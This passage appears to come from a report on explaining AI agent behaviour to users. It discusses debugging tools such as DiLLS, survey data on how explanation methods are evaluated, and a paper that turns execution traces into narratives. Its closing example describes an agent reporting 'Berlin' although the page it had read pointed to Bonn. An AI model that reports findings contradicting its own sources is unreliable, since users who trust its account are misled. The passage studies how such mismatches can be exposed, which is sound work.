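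Neither XAGEN nor DiLLS has been tested this way. In the DiLLS study, participants' confidence rose by more than a point on a five-point scale, but nobody knows whether their diagnoses were correct. Participants gave good reasons for their confidence, such as being able to keep track of what they had already examined. One said that with the plain log, they checked constantly because they worried about missing a possible cause. A tool that relieves this worry saves time if its summaries are accurate, but if they leave something out, users might miss what they would have found by checking more.

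In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 59 per cent of respondents had wanted to increase trust, and 53 per cent had wanted to find faults in a model. Only 12 per cent had evaluated their explanations with a user study. Together with the earlier finding that explanations of wrong answers often persuade people, this makes it risky to treat users' satisfaction as evidence that an explanation is true.

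Explanations for people who only use agents have received less attention than tools for developers, according to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026). It proposes turning a trace into a step-by-step report and then into a short narrative for the user. The report is meant to expose mismatches between the information an agent had and what it did. For the Berlin run, the narrative could mention that the researcher had a page on the parliament's history but reported a city that contradicts it. The narrative wouldn't establish why the researcher wrote "Berlin", but if it linked to the page, the user could find "Bonn" there without trusting the explanation.
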